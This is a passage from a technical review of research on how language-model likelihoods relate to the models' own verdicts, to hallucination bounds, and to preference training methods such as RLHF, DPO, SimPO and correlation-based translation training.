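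On HumanEval, subtracting the log-probability without a prompt lowered likelihood's correlation with the model's verdicts on which programs were correct from 0.341 to 0.224, though it made likelihood a better guide to which programs worked. This result, from Rodriguez and colleagues' own table, contradicts their statement that both corrections improve both measures on every task.

The subtraction also removes much of the effect of length, since both terms are sums over tokens, and this may account for part of the improvement. Length matters on IFEval, where some short, generic responses that broke the instructions had high likelihoods. A length-normalized score would have helped separate the effect of length from that of common wording, but the comparison doesn't include one.

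The way the researchers built the IFEval set could also favour the correction that needs less computation, which subtracts a response's log-probability without a prompt. GPT-4o mini wrote the right responses from rephrased versions of each prompt and the wrong ones from versions that violated its requirements. As the earlier section on wording showed, this correction ranks responses by how much they raise the probability of the original prompt. On this set, that is close to detecting which version of the prompt GPT-4o mini was given.

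The HumanEval set has a more serious problem. Rodriguez and colleagues changed the variable names in all the correct solutions to capitals so that a model would assign these programs low probability. In their published example, the wrong solution keeps its lower-case names. The test was therefore designed to make raw likelihood perform poorly, and a model trained on such data could learn to recognize correct programs by their capital letters.

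### Training likelihoods to follow verdicts

The training method, FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment), takes pairs of responses to the same prompt for which the model's verdicts clearly differ. Write y⁺ for the response with the higher validator score, y⁻ for the other and s for the corrected generator score. The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y^+) - s(x, y^-)\big)$$

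The method trains the generator to rank responses as the validator does. For responses with known labels, two further terms raise the likelihood of correct responses and of correct yes/no verdicts. It also discards labelled pairs whose labels contradict the direction of training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the labels rather than from consistency.

These are the AUROCs of the generator scores on prompts held out from training. Every row, including the first, uses whichever correction had worked best for that task without training:

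| Training | IFEval, Gemma | IFEval, Qwen | HumanEval, Gemma | HumanEval, Qwen | Categories, Gemma | Categories, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.782 | 0.693 | 0.729 | 0.657 | 0.812 | 0.735 |
| Labels only | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.845 | 0.941 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| *RankAlign* | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.869 | 0.902 | 0.916 | 0.882 |
| FLORA, no-prompt correction | 0.851 | 0.796 | 0.922 | 0.832 | 0.925 | 0.873 |
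| FLORA, wrong-answer correction | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.882 |

One version of FLORA had the best score in four settings and tied with *RankAlign* in a fifth. In the sixth, HumanEval with Qwen, training on labels alone did best, raising the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.941. This result would be expected if the right answers could be identified by their capital letters, though the model may also have learned something about programs from the labels.

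Correcting for frequency during training seems to help. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained on raw likelihoods and corrected the scores only at test time, the AUROC was lower by 0.066 on IFEval, 0.063 on HumanEval and 0.016 on categories.

On IFEval, however, training with the wrong-answer correction made both models worse at ranking responses than they were without training. For Qwen, the correlation between likelihoods and verdicts rose from 0.215 to 0.447, but the AUROC fell from 0.693 to 0.660. A model's likelihoods can therefore agree more with its verdicts without getting better at identifying correct responses.

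The verdicts' accuracy rose on IFEval and HumanEval and fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points on categories, a drop within the margin of error. Rodriguez and colleagues scored only fixed sets of responses, so they don't show that the trained models write better answers.

### Turning likelihoods into a validity test

Kalai and colleagues' theorem treats a language model as a distribution q over plausible responses and doesn't depend on a model of belief. The responses are divided into a set V of valid responses and a set E of errors. The training text, with distribution D, contains no errors.

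The theorem imagines a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A simple classifier labels each item by its likelihood, calling it valid if q(y) is above 1/|E| and an error otherwise. Here |E| is the number of possible errors. If A is the set of responses above the threshold, the theorem is

$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |q(A) - D(A)|$$

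where err_gen is the probability that the model generates an error and err_class is the classifier's error rate. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. Pre-training should keep it small, for the reason given in the section on calibration.

Take a question about one person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training text always gives the date. Four invented models would fare as follows:

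| Model's probabilities | Classifier's error rate | Lower bound on generation errors | Actual generation errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/365 on every date | 50% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 95% on the right date, the rest spread evenly | 0% | none | 5% |
| 60% on the right date, 40% on one wrong date | 0.14% | none | 40% |
| 100% on "I don't know" | 50% | none | 0% |

The model in the first row has no information about the date. All its probabilities are just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the right date along with the wrong ones, and the bound is almost exact. The model in the last row makes no errors, even though its classifier is just as bad. It puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the training text, which makes δ equal to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

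The proof looks separately at the responses above and below the threshold:

1. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
2. Below it, the mistakes are valid responses that the classifier rejects. Valid responses make up half the test, so doubling this part of the classification error gives the share of the training text that lies below the threshold.
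3. The model's own probability below the threshold is within δ of that share. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, because none of them has a probability above 1/|E|. Errors must account for the rest.
4. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

With many prompts, the theorem uses the largest number of valid responses for any prompt and the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so including even one makes the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions and illustrate it with an older type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end in "his mind". Such a model makes the same predictions for both, so it must be wrong at least half the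 time across the two sentences.

### Why calibrated models must hallucinate

The bound matters most for facts that a model cannot work out. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already studied this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Nobody could infer such a fact from other facts, and nearly all made-up sentences like it would be false.

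Suppose a model learns from n documents that contain only true statements, at most one each. Let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. False statements outnumber true ones by at least e^s to 1, and the training data give no reason to think any unseen statement more likely than another. Then, with probability at least 1 − η,

$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \ge M - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

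where Mis is the model's miscalibration, measured over statements rather than strings. With a million documents, a million false statements for each true one and η = 0.01, the last two terms come to less than 0.007. If half the documents contain a fact that appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model must therefore hallucinate at least 49% of the time.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact that the data lacked. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text, but it can't tell which of them are true, and almost all of them are false.

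Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. They construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most M. It memorizes the facts it has seen and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all other statements, so the true and false ones among them have the same likelihood.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to "I don't know" answers. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% figure is the limit for very large datasets; assuming perfect calibration, their formula gives about 19% for a billion training examples and 8% for a million. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries. Base models also get book and article references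 wrong, but most references appear repeatedly, so Kalai and Vempala suspect the cause is limited model capacity.

The result also doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. A model can avoid it by answering "I don't know", but its output then no longer matches its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### Why the classifier is not the model's verdict

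According to the 2026 paper, any language model "implicitly answers" whether each response is valid. But these answers come from a classifier constructed for the proof. Someone outside the model chooses the classifier's threshold, which requires knowing how many errors are possible. The theorem does not cover what the model would say if asked whether a response is valid.

The inequality also shows only that a calibrated model must make many errors if the classifier is bad. The classifier can have a low error rate even when likelihood doesn't identify the truth. For example, the third model in the birthday table gives 40% of its probability to one wrong date, which the classifier accepts as valid. The classifier's error rate is still only 0.14%, because the test picks wrong dates at random and rarely picks this one. Accepting a popular misconception, of the kind that *TruthfulQA* collects,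 would likewise barely raise the error rate.

A model may also recognize an error that its training leads it to make. Kalai and Vempala cite evidence that models can often detect their own hallucinations, which they consider consistent with their theorem. They argue that even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

Rodriguez and colleagues' agent would also reject nearly every answer it gave if it were asked for a person's birthday and knew nothing about it. It would assign each date a probability of 1/365, draw one possibility, and state that date, so its answer would be true according to the possibility it drew. Asked whether that date is right, it would say no with a probability of 364/365, even though its likelihoods and verdicts are fully consistent with each other.

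## What preference training does to likelihoods

A base model's likelihoods estimate how probable a text is, regardless of whether anyone approves of it. Preference training aims to make them reflect approval as well, using comparisons in which people or another model pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) illustrate this aim in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If half of all people hold a misconception, a model should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

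If preference training succeeds, a response's likelihood might become a measure of approval, primarily the raters' approval. The model's own judgment of the response could still differ from theirs.

### Reward added to old predictability

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x, y) that imitates the raters' choices. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the old model. A candidate model p scores

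$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The best possible model for this objective has a simple form:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes

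$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is a penalty for differing from p_new, and it is zero only when p equals p_new. Taking logs of the solution gives

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The old log-probability is still there in full, along with its dependence on length, tokenization and common wording. Training only adds the reward on top. (This is one reason why post-training often damages calibration.)

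Suppose the old model has just two possible responses to a prompt, a stock reply and an unusual one that raters like better. With invented numbers and β = 0.5:

| | Old probability | Reward | New probability | β × change in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock reply | 0.98 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Unusual reply | 0.02 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Even after perfect training, the model gives the less rewarded reply almost seven times the probability of the other. The order would reverse only if β were below about 0.26. The probabilities of long responses can differ by far more before preference training. If their log-probabilities initially differed by 50, a reward gap of 1 would reverse the order only with β below 0.02.

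The last column does recover the reward. The two changes differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. In general,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Since Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, the change in log-probability ranks those responses by reward. It can't rank responses to different prompts, because Z(x) varies between prompts and takes too much computation to calculate. By contrast, likelihood itself was more informative in Zenn and Geiping's tests when compared across questions than when compared among responses to the same question.

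### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used this equation to skip the reward model. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If y_w is the response the raters preferred and y_l the one they rejected, that chance is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z(x), which leaves quantities that anyone with both models can compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model p_θ to make the observed choices probable:

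$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward, β times the increase in that response's log-probability from training. Like the frequency corrections described earlier, it subtracts a baseline, but here the baseline is the old model's log-probability for the response given the prompt. In the two-reply example, the implicit rewards imply a 73% chance that raters will choose the unusual reply, though the model writes the stock reply 87% of the time.

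DPO can improve what a model writes. When Rafailov and colleagues used it to train a model to summarize forum posts, GPT-4 rated the model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with RLHF. These results don't show whether the DPO model also came to assign higher likelihoods to the responses raters preferred than to the ones they rejected.

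### Preferred responses are often less likely

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of several public preference datasets to test open models trained with RLHF or DPO. Most models scored below 60%.

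They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a fraction a of raters prefers y_w, the ideal model satisfies

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If three quarters of raters agree and β is 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ideal training would correct the order of any pair in which the old model favoured the rejected response by less than 11 nats. With β = 1, it would do so only for gaps below 1.1 nats.

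These are the results on AlpacaFarm, one of the datasets. The ideal figures are medians over a range of values of β:

| Model | Per-token average: actual | Per-token average: ideal | Sum: actual | Sum: ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

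The sums do worse than chance, probably because raters tend to prefer the longer response. The averages do barely better than chance. The ceilings need some caution. A unanimous vote makes the ideal ratio infinite, so Chen and colleagues replaced those votes with a value just below 1, which still raises the ceilings.

The models may also have learned from raters with different preferences. To study the training itself, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on one dataset, then checked how each model ordered pairs of responses from the training data. When Pythia's loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had ordered wrongly before training. Training reduced the loss mostly by widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

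The loss function allows this. Let c be the old model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. The trained model has the right order exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Training starts with a loss of 0.69 on every pair, because the new and old models are identical. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss has to fall below 0.13 before the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. With c = 50, it has to fall below 0.007. Training can therefore lower the loss on a pair substantially and still stop long before the order changes.

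*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) supports this account. It found that in almost half of the training pairs where DPO's implicit reward favoured the preferred response, that response still had the lower average log-probability per token. The models had learned those preferences, but they showed up in how the likelihood had changed from the old model's, not in the likelihood itself. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes this mismatch as common in DPO.

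Higher ranking accuracy isn't always desirable either, because a model can apparently get better at ranking existing responses but worse at writing its own. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy rose early in training along with the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge prefers its output to a competitor's. Later, as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

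### When the preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of two responses. If the preferred response falls from −100 to −110 and the rejected one from −105 to −140, the gap widens from 5 to 30 and the loss decreases, though both responses have become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it occurs on test data as well as on the training pairs.

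The lost probability has to go somewhere. Razin and colleagues followed it in the simplest setting they could build, with one prompt that states an opinion and one-token replies that agree or disagree. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred reply, then ran DPO. The table gives the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred reply | Replies that gained |
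| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |

In the first row, the displacement is harmless because the model still agrees, but with different capitalization or spacing. Anyone who scored only the string "Yes" would wrongly conclude that it had stopped agreeing. In the last row, training the model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

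A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network stores a single number for how affirmative each word is, with −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the model's internal state in the direction of their difference, −2 − (−3) = +1, which is towards agreement. A small step η in that direction changes each word's score by η times its number. The score for "Never" falls by 3η and the score for "No" by only 2η, so the gap widens as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises by 2η. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the words' own numbers. Razin and colleagues still find the same cause, which is that the preferred and rejected responses are too similar inside the model.

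To test this on ordinary data, they used the model's activations to score how similar the two responses in each pair were, then trained on sets of 512 pairs. The more similar the responses in a set's pairs were, the more probability the preferred responses lost. Training on the least similar pairs made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

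Displacement can also harm a model's behaviour. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, because the models already refused most of the requests. After DPO, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar prevented the drop. DPO often improves models in general use, so displacement is probably harmless in many cases.

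A response that raters like can also lose probability if the model overestimates how often it wins. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's likelihood when the response wins more comparisons than the model's implicit rewards predict. If it wins 70% of its comparisons but the implicit rewards predict 80%, the step lowers its likelihood. A fall in likelihood during preference training is therefore poor evidence that raters, or the model, disapprove of a response.

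### Implicit and explicit reward models

If the change in a response's log-probability measures the reward, one could use it to judge new responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this implicit reward with an explicit one, which a small linear layer computes from the model's activations after the whole response. Both kinds of reward model can be trained from the same language model, with the same comparisons and loss. Earlier studies had found that the implicit kind usually ranks new responses less accurately.

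Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to produce them, so it doesn't have the harder task of learning both. It can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a reward margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^{δ/β}. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that factor is about 7.4, so correct responses that began with a total probability of one in a billion would still almost never appear.

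They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never generated a correct route. A change in likelihood can thus reflect a correct judgment about responses that the model is practically unable to write.

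The weakness of implicit rewards is that they depend on exact wording. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases with the same meanings, the explicit model was still always right, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another that would fit in the same place, much as synonyms compete for probability in an ordinary likelihood.

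With real preference data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the differences were smaller. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
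| Mathematics | Mathematics in another form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards aren't always worse. The implicit models clearly led where models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, and they roughly tied with the explicit ones in two other rows. Dropping the old model's score from the implicit reward didn't remove the gap, which suggests that the problem comes from using likelihoods, not from the subtraction.

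Razin and colleagues also tested a third kind of reward model, whose reward is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. This is similar to the P(True) score described earlier. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for this kind too. With the same preference training, a model's probability of "Yes" therefore generalizes to new wordings better than its likelihood of the response does.

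### A trade-off with the old model's likelihood

The tuned-model formula also predicts how reward relates to the old likelihood among a tuned model's own outputs. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the fact that ordinary samples, unlike the most likely text, have an average log-probability close to minus the entropy H of the model that produced them. For a large set of outputs from the tuned model, the formula then gives

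$$\overline{\log p_{\text{old}}} + \frac{\overline{r}}{\beta} \approx \log Z - H$$

where the bars mean averages over the set. The right-hand side is constant, so a higher average reward has to go with a lower average likelihood under the old model. If the constant is −40 and β is 0.1, a set with an average reward of 1 has an average old log-probability of −50, and a set with an average reward of 2 has −60.

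Tan and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 2 7B trained by RLHF to be helpful. They sampled 2,000 responses under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, then resampled each batch to build 2,000 larger sets. Average reward and average old log-probability had a correlation of −0.93 across the sets, but the rank correlation across individual responses was 0.38. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when the data are grouped.

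The −0.93 correlation supports the derivation less directly than it appears to. Among sets drawn in the same way, the correlation between set averages equals the correlation between individual responses, so grouping alone can't reverse its sign. Each resampled set contained 200,000 draws, so sets from the same setting were almost identical. The −0.93 therefore mostly reflects differences between the 25 sampling settings, while the derivation covers one setting at a time. The positive correlation comes from pooled responses to 1,000 prompts, so it may partly reflect differences between prompts.

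One version of the trade-off holds exactly for an ideally tuned model. If two responses to a prompt are equally likely after tuning, the one with the higher reward must have been less likely before it. Equally likely responses can therefore have quite different rewards.

### Training likelihood to track quality

Developers can also train the likelihood itself to rank responses, without subtracting the old model's score. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) does this with the loss

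$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first part is zero once the preferred response leads by at least δ nats. The second part, weighted by λ, keeps the preferred response likely in absolute terms, which counteracts displacement.

SLiC uses the summed log-probability, so length gets in the way. When the preferred response is longer, its sum usually starts out lower, and the model has to inflate the probabilities of tokens in long responses to close the gap. Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, compares per-token averages instead and requires a lead of γ:

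$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here T_w and T_l are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's own. These are the win rates after a correction for length:

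| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% | – | – |

When SimPO was trained without dividing the log-probability by response length, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its average log-probability per token had a rank correlation of 0.82 with response length. The correlation was 0.34 for SimPO with the division and 0.59 for DPO, so the trained likelihood still depended on length to some extent.

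Win rates measure the quality of a model's own responses, but Meng and colleagues also tested how well models ranked held-out pairs. SimPO's length-normalized likelihood agreed with the preference labels more often than DPO's implicit reward did. Raising γ improved this agreement further, while the win rate first rose and then fell. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model with the most accurate rankings was not the one that wrote the best responses.

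Translation offers a more direct test, because researchers there already need scores for quality. Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, trained models so that likelihood would track quality among translations of the same sentence:

1. Take about 2,000 English sentences and have GPT-4o mini translate each one 16 times into each target language.
2. Score every translation with CometKiwi-XXL, a program that estimates translation quality without a reference translation.
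3. Train the model to maximize the Pearson correlation between its log-likelihoods and these scores within each group of 16, while also fine-tuning it on the best translations.

Unlike a loss based on pairs, this correlation takes into account how much better one translation is than another. The method also improved the translations. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score over nine languages on XCOMET, an automatic measure, rose from 86.7 to 89.4, compared with 88.6 for a standard preference method that used only the best and worst translations. Because the training scores also came from automatic measures, some of the gain could reflect biases the measures share.

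Wu and Monz then used the trained likelihood as a quality estimate for existing English-to-German translations. Fine-tuning on good translations alone raised its rank correlation with the reference quality scores from about 0.515 to 0.54. Training for correlation raised it further, and the 13-billion-parameter version did better than CometKiwi, a widely used quality estimator trained on human ratings. The method uses human ratings only indirectly, through the program that scored the training translations.

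A likelihood trained this way reflects the scoring program's ratings, whereas FLORA trains likelihoods to follow the model's own yes/no verdicts. The likelihood trained on the program's ratings also keeps a bias from before the training. Wu and Monz found that it gives much higher scores to translations the model wrote itself, and they expect this to be a general weakness of quality estimates based on likelihood. A model assigns high likelihood to text it would have written, and training on another system's translations does little to correct for that.
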